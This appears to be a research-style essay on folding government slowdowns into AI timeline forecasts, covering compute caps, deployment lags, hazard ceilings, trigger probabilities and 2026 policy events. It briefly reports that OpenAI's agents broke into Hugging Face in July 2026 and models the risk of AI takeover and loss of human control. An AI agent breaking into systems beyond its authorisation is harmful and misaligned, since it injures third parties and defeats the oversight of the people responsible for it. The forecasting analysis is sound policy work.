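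A delay of a year is plausible given the brake factors above. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company without a cap, 64 per cent of compute goes into capability research, so the cap would leave just under a quarter of that compute. Tadepalli's exponent then gives a brake factor of 0.52, while scaling down the sixfold slowdown from the modified AI Futures Model gives about 0.32. If the factor is constant and in that range, a year's delay means that the progress would otherwise have taken between 6 and 13 months. This fits the group's expectation of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. But compute would continue to grow under the cap, so a constant factor probably overstates the delay.

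### Lags on the models that do research

A company could also keep all its compute but have to wait before using a new model for AI research. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and committed to trying a 14-day one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Model's results for both. The longer wait is assumed to start in January 2027 and to cover every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

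| Waiting period | Median delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Median delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because every generation of models has to wait. Each generation starts contributing to research late, which makes the next one late even before its own wait begins. A single postponement does not accumulate in this way. In the same model, delaying one large training run by six weeks while research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

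A lag slows research most when AI is improving fastest, as with the nine-month rule described earlier. In Gan's takeoff model, research is ten times as fast at capability 1 as at capability 0, for the same compute. The brake factor of a lag is therefore 10 to the power of minus the capability gained during the lag. Research runs at 79 per cent of the speed it could have reached with the newest model if capability rises by 0.1 during the lag, and at 32 per cent if it rises by 0.5.

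Suppose that in the running example, research speed doubles with every 10 points of capability, and governments impose a nine-month lag. The lag slows progress, which narrows the gap between the old model and the new one, so the pace settles where the two effects balance. The table treats that pace as steady over 10 points and compares the lag with a rule that always multiplies the pace by 0.62.

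| Pace with the newest model (points a year) | Pace with the lag | Brake factor of the lag | Extra time per 10 points, lag | Extra time per 10 points, constant factor of 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.3 | 0.62 | 4.9 months | 4.9 months |
| 30 | 14.3 | 0.48 | 4.4 months | 2.5 months |
| 60 | 20.6 | 0.34 | 3.8 months | 1.2 months |

The delay from the lag barely depends on the pace. A forecaster who expects such a rule could therefore approximate its effect by adding four or five months for every 10 points of capability, much as in the fixed-delay treatment. The AI Futures Project sees a political advantage in the lag, since people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should also expect to lose little from it.

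Gan quantifies a drawback of late delay. A 21-month lag and the compute floors above each delay milestones by at most a year. If safety research achieved nothing, the floors would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the lag would raise it by 16.8, because the lag keeps companies operating the most dangerous systems for longer. The extra time helps only if researchers can use it to make those systems safer.

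In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a forum post they call rougher than usual, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows development immediately and a lag does more in the long term. They also consider a freeze, under which companies may never use models above a set capability for AI research. In the running example, a freeze at level 20 has no effect until capability passes 20. After that, its brake factor falls to 0.71 at level 25 and 0.5 at level 30, as the permitted models fall further behind. A freeze is therefore a brake whose strength depends directly on capability, but elifland and romeo assume it is adopted.

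### A ceiling on the hazard of catastrophe

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan indexes the slowdown to danger, using the ceiling on monthly hazard described earlier. The hazard is the risk of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The ceiling begins to slow the company after 13 months of takeoff, and the company moves the freed compute into safety research.

The model calculates when the ceiling begins to slow development and by how much. Gan assumes that the ceiling exists, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that the company obeys. The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which full-speed takeoff has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan notes that other estimates are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers give medians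 of 5 to 10 per cent.

A hazard ceiling of 0.0492 a month, which delays milestones by at most a year, lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 10.5 percentage points, to 64.5 per cent. The ceiling prevents the extreme hazards at the end of a full-speed takeoff but allows a substantial hazard to persist for a long time. Seventeen months at the ceiling add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.84, which by itself implies a 57 per cent chance of catastrophe.

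Another policy in the same work does far better for the same delay. For the first year, the company puts all its compute into safety research while capability stands still. It then follows the full-speed path exactly one year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research initially needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. Even if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as Gan's central assumption, this policy keeps the hazard under the ceiling throughout and leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. At the central assumption, the chance is 2 per cent.

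These figures depend on some generous assumptions. Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to a guess by the AI Futures Project that regulation could reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The figures also depend on the danger ending when takeoff does, and on what researchers learn from weak models protecting fully against strong ones. If half of what they learned became useless during takeoff, safety research would have to be about 1.07 times as productive as the central assumption for the policy to stay within the ceiling. A company also seems unlikely to volunteer for this policy, because its customers would receive nothing for two and a half years.

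For a timeline forecast, the learn-first policy is a fixed delay of one year. The delay from a hazard ceiling is much harder to forecast because it depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. If Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75 per cent but halves the productivity, the same ceiling delays milestones by up to 25 months instead of 12. At a quarter of the productivity, the delay is 52 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percentage points higher than with no ceiling because the company spends so long at a dangerous level. Compute floors fix the dates whatever safety research achieves, but leave the risk uncertain. A forecaster who expects a hazard ceiling therefore needs a probability distribution for the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

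Some regulation in these models requires no adjustment to the timeline. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking compute for safety research from capability research with taking it from customers. If it comes from customers, capability arrives on the same dates as before, so the brake factor is 1. Making most of this transfer early in takeoff reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower.

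### A model in which harm leads to regulation

In 2026, participants in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built a system dynamics model in which AI progress leads to the regulation that slows it. Such models represent quantities as stocks that fill and drain, and link them in feedback loops. In this one, more capable AI attracts investment and provides better research tools, which make AI more capable still. More capable AI also causes present harm and raises fears of future harm, both of which increase public grievance. Grievance leads to regulation, which limits capability. Activists speed up the conversion of grievance into law, while companies with an interest in the technology obstruct that process.

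The team also built a much smaller model of one loop, in which a growing capacity meets a limit that grows in response. These equations reproduce the behaviour that the team describes, with x for capability and y for the limiting effect of regulation:

x′ = a × (x − y)

y′ = k × (x − y)

The prime marks mean the rate of change per year. Capability grows in proportion to the gap between capability and regulation, at a rate a, and regulation responds to the same gap at a rate k. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap changes at the rate (a − k). If k is smaller than a, the gap and capability both grow exponentially. If k equals a, the gap is constant and capability grows in a straight line. If k is larger than a, the gap closes and capability levels off.

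The table starts with capability at 10 and regulation at 0, and sets a to 0.5 a year.

| Response rate k | Capability after 4 years | Capability after 8 years | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44 | 138 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 30 | 50 | no limit |
| 0.6 | 26 | 38 | 60 |
| 1 | 19 | 20 | 20 |

Capability can level off and still pass the point of transformative AI. With k at 0.6, regulation eventually stops progress, but at twice the transformative level of 30. Keeping capability below 30 for good requires a k of at least 0.75. The eventual level is also very sensitive to k when k is close to a, so a forecaster could be sure that governments would respond faster than AI accelerates and still be able to say little about where progress would stop.

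The equations also show what happens when AI speeds up its own development. If k is 1 and a doubles from 0.5 to 1, capability grows without limit, even though governments respond to each gap as fast as before. As with the per-month hazard, a political system that works at a fixed speed achieves less when progress is faster.

This is the only one of these models in which the brake arises from AI's effects on society, but it is poor evidence about when a brake will come. The team scored every variable from 0 to 1, where an AI capability of 1 means full human-level AI, and replaced sudden incidents with a smooth rate. They treated implausible results as a reason to reconsider the model's logic, so its results partly reflect what they already believed. They did not test how sensitive the results are to the parameters, and left that for future work because of limits on time and tools. They present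 the model mainly as a way to make assumptions explicit. The model also produces a single path for each set of parameters, with no probability that regulation arrives early, late or never.

### The missing probability

Other recent work comes close to a trigger function but does not supply the probability. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Model by assuming that AI is slow to acquire the judgement needed to tell real progress from good test scores. Without pacing, the adapted model gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI in February 2029, or in June 2027 if that judgement improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes. Pacing in the model is a requirement that humans understand and answer for the research, which gives them more work and so restricts labour rather than compute. By Tadepalli's formula, halving the total labour of people and AI systems would give a brake factor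 of 0.68, a slightly stronger brake than halving compute. This pacing requirement is an assumption, as in the other models.

Another proposal does use a capability index as its trigger. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, wants companies to devote a quarter of their compute to safety once the ECI reaches 205, and more after that. The post cites an estimate of 210 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. If the ECI rises 15 points a year, the rule would start about four months before that milestone, and at 29 points a year, about two months before. It would delay the milestone only if companies took the compute from capability research rather than from serving customers. ptd thinks companies could be persuaded to accept the rule, but gives no probability that they will.

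In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try pacing in the near future as capabilities grow and incidents continue, and thinks that sooner or later "the speed of progress will start freaking people out". This is a trigger function in words, with capability, incidents and speed as index variables. Leicht gives no numbers, and governments that try to pace AI may not succeed.

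A forecaster could still build a trigger function onto an existing model. The AI Futures Project has already run its compute floors with several starting times, and each such run gives the arrival dates for a brake that starts at a particular point. A trigger function would supply the weights. Suppose governments in the running example may halve the pace at one of three levels, with these invented probabilities:

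| Level at which the brake starts | Probability | Arrival at level 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 per cent | month 36 |
| 20 | 20 per cent | month 32 |
| 25 | 20 per cent | month 28 |
| No brake | 50 per cent | month 24 |

The average arrival is in month 27.6, and there is a 30 per cent chance that AI arrives after month 30. Forecasters can use the existing models to fill in the last column for many kinds of rule. They have to get the probabilities from elsewhere, and can't use the same ones for every simulated future. Under a per-month hazard, each of these brakes is less likely in the simulated futures where AI progresses faster.

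## Estimating the trigger, and whether forecasts should include it

A forecaster could estimate the missing probabilities from history, current politics or expert judgement. History is the least useful of these, because governments have done very little so far that would count as a response, and because capability, deployment and incidents have all risen together, so it is hard to tell which of them governments respond to.

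### One history, several explanations

Suppose capability has risen by 15 points a year for three years, and AI has caused three serious incidents a year. Three forecasters disagree about what makes governments act. One thinks they act at random, with a hazard of 0.3 a year. Another thinks each capability point adds a hazard of 0.02. The third thinks each serious incident has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a brake. At the past pace, all three theories imply a hazard of 0.3 a year and a 41 per cent chance of three years without a brake. In statistical terms, the data do not identify the cause, because different causes would have produced the same data.

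The theories give different predictions only for a year unlike the earlier ones:

| Next year | Chance of a brake if governments act at random | If they respond to capability | If they respond to incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points, 3 incidents | 26 per cent | 26 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 30 points, 3 incidents | 26 per cent | 45 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 15 points, 12 incidents | 26 per cent | 26 per cent | 70 per cent |

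The recent acceleration at Anthropic could help separate the effect of capability from the effect of time, but one fast year is weak evidence. If capability rises by 29 points in a year, the chance of no brake is 74 per cent under the random theory and 56 per cent under the capability theory. A forecaster who gave the two theories even odds and then saw no brake that year should raise the probability of the random theory only to 57 per cent.

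Sudden incidents are more informative, because capability barely changes in the weeks around them. If legislators introduced far more AI bills in the three months after a disaster than in the three months before it, the disaster would be the likely reason. The most alarming incident of 2026 happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But capability was also speeding up then, which makes the incident's effect harder to isolate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for wanting AI companies to slow down, the break-in and the fact that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about that summer.

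Amodei adds that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. His trigger therefore seems to have depended on the level of capability, how fast it was improving and an incident. Even he may not know whether any one of these would have been enough.

Another way to estimate the trigger is to compare countries. Governments in Washington, Brussels and Beijing see roughly the same models, but their citizens use AI to different degrees and suffer different incidents. If incidents are the main trigger, the countries that suffer them should act first. However, these governments also differ in their institutions and in how much they would lose by slowing down. They also watch each other, so a slowdown in one country may cause a slowdown in another.

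### What a record without brakes proves

A forecaster counting past brakes must first define the term. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. That order was about privacy and affected only the chatbot's use. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to slow AI development in China, a rival. If a brake means a binding limit that a national government puts on how fast its own companies develop AI, there appear to have been none.

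A record without a brake still gives an upper bound on the hazard. Suppose capability has risen by 45 points without a brake, which takes three years at 15 points a year. If the hazard is a constant μ per point, the chance of seeing no brake over that rise is exp(−45μ). This chance is 5 per cent when μ is about 3/45, or 0.067 per point, and lower for any higher hazard, so 0.067 is an approximate 95 per cent upper bound. Dividing 3 by the amount of exposure to get this bound is known as the rule of three.

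The bound is very loose. A hazard of 0.067 per point is also the running example's per-step rate, which gives a 49 per cent chance of a brake between levels 20 and 30. The same record implies a per-month hazard of at most 3 divided by three years, or 1 a year, which is the running example's other rate. Forecasters can't use the record to rule out either roughly even odds of a brake before transformative AI or a much lower chance.

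| Constant hazard per point | Chance of 45 points without a brake | Chance of a brake in the next 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.067 | 5 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 0.036 | 20 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 0.015 | 50 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 0.005 | 80 per cent | 5 per cent |

Even this bound assumes a constant hazard, whereas a trigger function has a hazard that changes. If the hazard is zero below a trigger level that AI has not reached, the record contains no information about what happens above that level. The same is nearly true of a smooth curve such as the earlier logistic hazard with its midpoint at level 20, which adds up to only 0.006 over the 45 points before today's level of 0. A forecaster who believed in that curve would have given a 99.4 per cent chance of no brake so far, and would still give a 50.5 per cent chance of a brake before level 30. A forecaster who was sure that governments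 would never act would have given a 100 per cent chance of no brake so far, so the record is very weak evidence for either view over the other.

The count itself is open to dispute. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with officials approving access customer by customer. A July CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people familiar with the matter who said officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models, but a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

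If the June request counts as one brake in 45 points, the 95 per cent upper bound rises to 0.105 brakes per point, and the chance of a brake in the next 10 points could be as high as 65 per cent. If it doesn't count, the upper bound on that chance is 49 per cent, and another year without a brake, at 15 points a year, would lower it to 39 per cent. Classifying this one ambiguous event therefore changes the estimate more than another year of data would. The request concerned who could use a finished model, so a forecaster of capability should probably leave it out, while a forecaster of economic effects should include it.

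### Accidents in other technologies

Other industries have longer records. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new reactors. In February 1980 it allowed a new reactor to begin low-power testing, and that August, about 17 months after the accident, it again granted a full-power licence. It licensed more than forty other reactors over the following nine years.

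The formal halt was therefore temporary, and most existing reactors kept running. New safety requirements had a longer-lasting effect, because they delayed plants under construction and made them more expensive. But American utilities had cut their orders before the accident, from about forty reactors in 1973 to only a handful a year from 1975, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction costs were already rising. A forecaster who attributed the whole decline of nuclear construction to the accident would greatly overestimate the regulatory slowdown.

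American drug regulation changed faster. Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill had struggled in Congress for more than a year when, in July 1962, newspapers reported how close thalidomide had come to the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. President Kennedy signed a stronger version of the bill on 10 October, less than three months later. The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 42 a year before the law to 16 a year afterwards. If the law caused the whole drop, the brake factor would be about 0.4, but the true effect was probably smaller, because the number had started to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too.

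In both cases, a means of responding existed before the accident. The nuclear regulator could already withhold licences, and Congress already had a bill. The chance that an incident leads to a regulatory slowdown therefore depends on what legislators and agencies have ready. For AI, the same incident could be more likely to produce a binding rule in 2027, with detailed bills in Congress, than in July 2026.

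These cases are a biased sample, however, because they are famous for the regulation that followed. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled much of its emergency cooling equipment, but the same commission did not suspend licensing. One halt after two serious accidents suggests a response rate of 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 99 per cent. For a better estimate, a forecaster would need a list of accidents compiled by someone who did not know how governments had responded.

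### Triggers and responses in 2026

AI had more possible triggers in 2026 than in any earlier year, and more responses.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order inviting companies to share models before release | Voluntary measure |
| Late June | News breaks that the administration has asked OpenAI to stagger GPT-5.6 | Government request |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Incident |
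| Summer | Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies sign the Pacing the Frontier letter | Proposal |
| September | Amodei calls for slower progress | Proposal |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Company restraint |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary measure |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI over the break-in | Lawsuit |
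| 19 November | Three members of the House publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act | Proposal |
| 30 November | OpenAI's leaders and Amodei publish separate plans | Proposals |
| 4 December | Congress has three major AI proposals before it, and none is law | Proposals |

There is no binding limit on the pace of development anywhere in the table.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company holding back. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether an AI behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited weeks rather than years. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period before it uses new models for AI research, a wait that would delay the main milestones by only a few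 weeks.

Company restraint doesn't count as a policy brake because it isn't a government action. It does affect a conditional forecast, because a forecaster who assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown" is making an assumption about companies as well as governments. Restraint can also make a government brake less likely. In Basu's account, the September accord makes industry self-regulation Washington's response to a run of safety failures. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely.

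The accord is having some effect on the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The auditors could raise the chance of a brake if a serious finding persuades officials to act, or lower it if a series of clean reports persuades them that they need not.

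People asking for a slower pace want very different things. The Pacing the Frontier letter, as quoted by the AI Futures Project, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which would prepare for a slowdown without starting one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. This is a trigger with capability as the index variable, although companies rather than governments would apply it.

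In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing, resident outside evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing. The government could block a model's internal use as well as its release. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", whereas Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. A forecaster who expected one of these plans to succeed could therefore choose a brake factor anywhere from 0 to nearly 1.

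Some industry proposals might reduce the chance of a regulatory slowdown. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House, and could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim also fears that passing it would prevent stronger rules later. Anyone who measured slowdown by the number of new AI laws would count such a law as evidence of a slowdown even if it made one less likely.

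California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the closest thing to a binding response to an incident. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state sued about four months after the attack, which is half the time AI takes to rise from level 20 to level 30 in the running example. A court could take years to decide, and a ruling would directly bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could carry on.

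### The federal proposals

According to Hashim and colleagues, all three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they would restrict, so forecasters should model them differently.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Suitable model |
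|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | A small chance of a block with each new model |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before each release | A per-step hazard, mainly on deployment |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast capability may grow | A cap on pace, which also covers internal models |

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would largely formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, passing it would make the present arrangement more durable but wouldn't slow AI development much further. The SAFE AI Act would change far more, because the government could test models before companies used them internally and could effectively ban fully automated AI research. It therefore matters most for internal milestones such as the Automated Coder, though most of its measures would start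 only after 18 months.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which should make votes on such bills easier to arrange. But President Trump has vowed not to "stifle" AI, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

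Elections complicate the trigger function because their dates don't depend on AI capability. If capability passes level 20 just before a presidential election, the response may depend more on who wins than on anything AI does. A forecaster could give each presidential term its own brake hazard. In the running example, suppose the hazard above level 20 is 0.2 a year under the current president and 1 a year under the next, who takes office four months after capability reaches 20. The chance of a brake before level 30 is then 33 per cent. If the pace doubles and the inauguration falls after capability reaches 30, the chance is 6 per cent.

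A forecaster should also separate the chance that a bill passes from the chance that it acts as a brake. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that Congress passes a law with pacing powers, and a 40 per cent chance that the regulator then uses them to limit capability before AI reaches the transformative level. The chance of a brake by this route is 10 per cent. The second number would be hard to estimate, even for someone who followed Congress closely, because it depends on officials who have not yet been appointed.

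### Questions for experts

Expert judgement could supply some of these numbers, but no published survey or forecasting question appears to cover how likely a binding limit on AI development would be at a given capability level or after a given kind of incident. The large surveys that Sarma and colleagues review are about when AI will reach various capability levels. A recent poll by Transformer, the publication Hashim and colleagues write for, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. That is evidence of public pressure, but governments often don't do what voters tell pollsters they want.

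A good question would specify the speed of progress as well as the level of capability. In the running example, forecasters could ask experts: "If capability reaches level 20 and no government has yet limited development, how likely is a binding limit before level 30?" They could ask it twice, first supposing that the rise takes eight months and then that it takes four. Suppose the experts answer 49 and 40 per cent. With a per-month hazard, the second answer should have been 28 per cent, and with a per-step hazard, it should have been 49. The answers imply that ζ, the exponent on pace in the earlier formula for the brake hazard, is about 0.6. This estimate would rest on opinion, but the historical record can't settle the value.

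A similar pair of questions could separate the effect of incidents from that of capability. Suppose experts think that, at level 20, the chance of a binding limit within six months is 5 per cent after an uneventful period and 35 per cent after an AI-assisted attack that kills a hundred people. By these estimates, the attack multiplies the hazard by about eight. Forecasters would have to combine this with an estimate of how often such attacks will happen.

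The condition that no government has yet acted is needed to make the experts' answers comparable. Without it, some would include futures in which an early brake had already slowed AI on its way to level 20, and others would leave them out.

Nobody knows how accurate the answers would be. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters have no track record on the arrival of human-level AI, because it has not happened, and that people who do well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. Researchers who know AI well are often inexperienced at forecasting, and skilled forecasters often know less about AI. Many questions about regulation, however, resolve quickly. By the end of 2027, for example, everyone will know whether Congress has passed one of the three proposals. Forecasters could build a track record on such questions before anyone has to rely on their estimates for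 higher levels of capability.

Governments could make the trigger easier to forecast by announcing it in advance. Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers set concrete points at which they will reassess their plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. A reassessment is not itself a slowdown, but if governments publicly committed to one, forecasters would at least know which index variable officials were watching and roughly when they expected to act.

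### Reasons to leave the brake out

With so little evidence, a forecaster may reasonably prefer not to model regulatory slowdown. The AI Futures Project left the slowdown out because it judged a purely technical forecast more informative. Such a forecast is also easier to learn from. If AI arrives two years later than implied by a forecast that combines technology and politics, critics can't easily tell which of the two the forecaster was wrong about.

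The most obvious objection to including a trigger is false precision. Suppose that, without a slowdown, a milestone has an 80 per cent chance of being reached by the end of 2027. If the chance that a brake prevents this could be anything from 0 to 49 per cent, the overall chance could be anything from 41 to 80 per cent. A forecaster who publishes 60 per cent hides most of that uncertainty, and readers may mistake an almost arbitrary political assumption for a result of the technical model. This is a good reason to publish a range, but a weaker reason to publish only the 80 per cent, because many readers will take that as the forecast of what will happen, which assumes a brake hazard of zero.

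Adding a regulatory trigger to a forecast risks double counting. Any slowing effect of existing rules is already in the trend that forecasters extrapolate. If capability would have risen by 16 points a year without those rules and actually rose by 15, a forecaster who then slows the trend to account for them counts them twice. Adjustments made by hand carry the same risk. In August, Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent, partly to allow for unknown factors. If political trouble was among them, a trigger function would add it a second time. The AI Futures Project's earlier confusion about what its forecasts covered shows that this risk is real. Forecasters can avoid it by stating what each adjustment covers and removing politics from existing adjustments before adding a trigger.

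Forecasts can also influence the policies they predict. Sarma and colleagues describe how Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of components on a chip became a target for the industry, which made it partly self-fulfilling. A forecast of imminent transformative AI could have the opposite effect, by alarming governments into preventing it.

Suppose, as before, that the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is 80 per cent without a slowdown, and that governments prevent it with a probability equal to 0.6 times the overall chance that forecasters publish. If forecasters publish 80 per cent, governments act with a probability of 48 per cent and the true chance falls to 42 per cent. If forecasters anticipate this and publish 42 per cent, governments are less likely to act, and the true chance rises to 60 per cent. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 54 per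 cent, since 0.8 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.54) = 0.54. To find it, forecasters would have to know how strongly governments respond to forecasts, which is even harder to estimate than how they respond to AI.

A conditional forecast avoids this loop. The 80 per cent figure remains correct however governments react, because it describes only the case where they do nothing. If governments imposed the pause that Lifland and colleagues want, the November forecast would have served its purpose without being wrong. But a conditional forecast can still change the technical path it describes. A prediction of transformative AI in 2027 might attract investment that speeds up development, or persuade companies to be more careful.

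### Readers who want an actual date

Whether a forecast should include the trigger depends partly on who will use it. A government deciding whether to slow AI needs to know what would happen with and without a slowdown, so a forecast that includes the government's probable decision is of little use for making that decision.

Most other readers don't control whether governments slow AI. A student choosing a profession, a pension fund choosing investments or a small company deciding whether to retrain its staff needs to know when AI will actually arrive. A forecast that assumes no regulation doesn't give them that date, and they are usually in a worse position than the forecasters to adjust it for politics.

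Publishing the two parts separately would serve both groups. Forecasters could give the distribution without a slowdown, then the trigger function, with a range for the brake hazard and stated assumptions about the brake factor and the response lag. Readers who disagreed about politics could replace the trigger and keep the rest. Forecasters could also update the technical distribution after a new study of AI research speeds, or the trigger if the SAFE AI Act passed. Experts in each subject could estimate the relevant part, so AI specialists wouldn't have to guess what Congress will do.

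Readers would need more than two summary numbers to recombine the parts, because a brake is more likely in some simulated futures than in others. In the earlier example, paces of 10, 15 and 30 points a year are equally likely, and a permanent halt has a hazard of 1 a year above level 20. A halt comes first in 47 per cent of cases. Someone who knew only that average would multiply the one-third chance of arrival within a year by 0.53 and get 18 per cent. The correct figure is 24 per cent, because only the fastest case arrives that early and it has a 28 per cent chance of being halted. Forecasters should therefore publish the simulated capability paths themselves, or a tool that applies the trigger to each path.

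Part of such a tool already exists. Lifland links to the AI Futures Model's online policy explorer, which shows how capability would develop under a chosen restriction. If users could also enter the probability of that restriction at each capability level, the same simulations would give both the conditional forecast and a forecast of the actual date.
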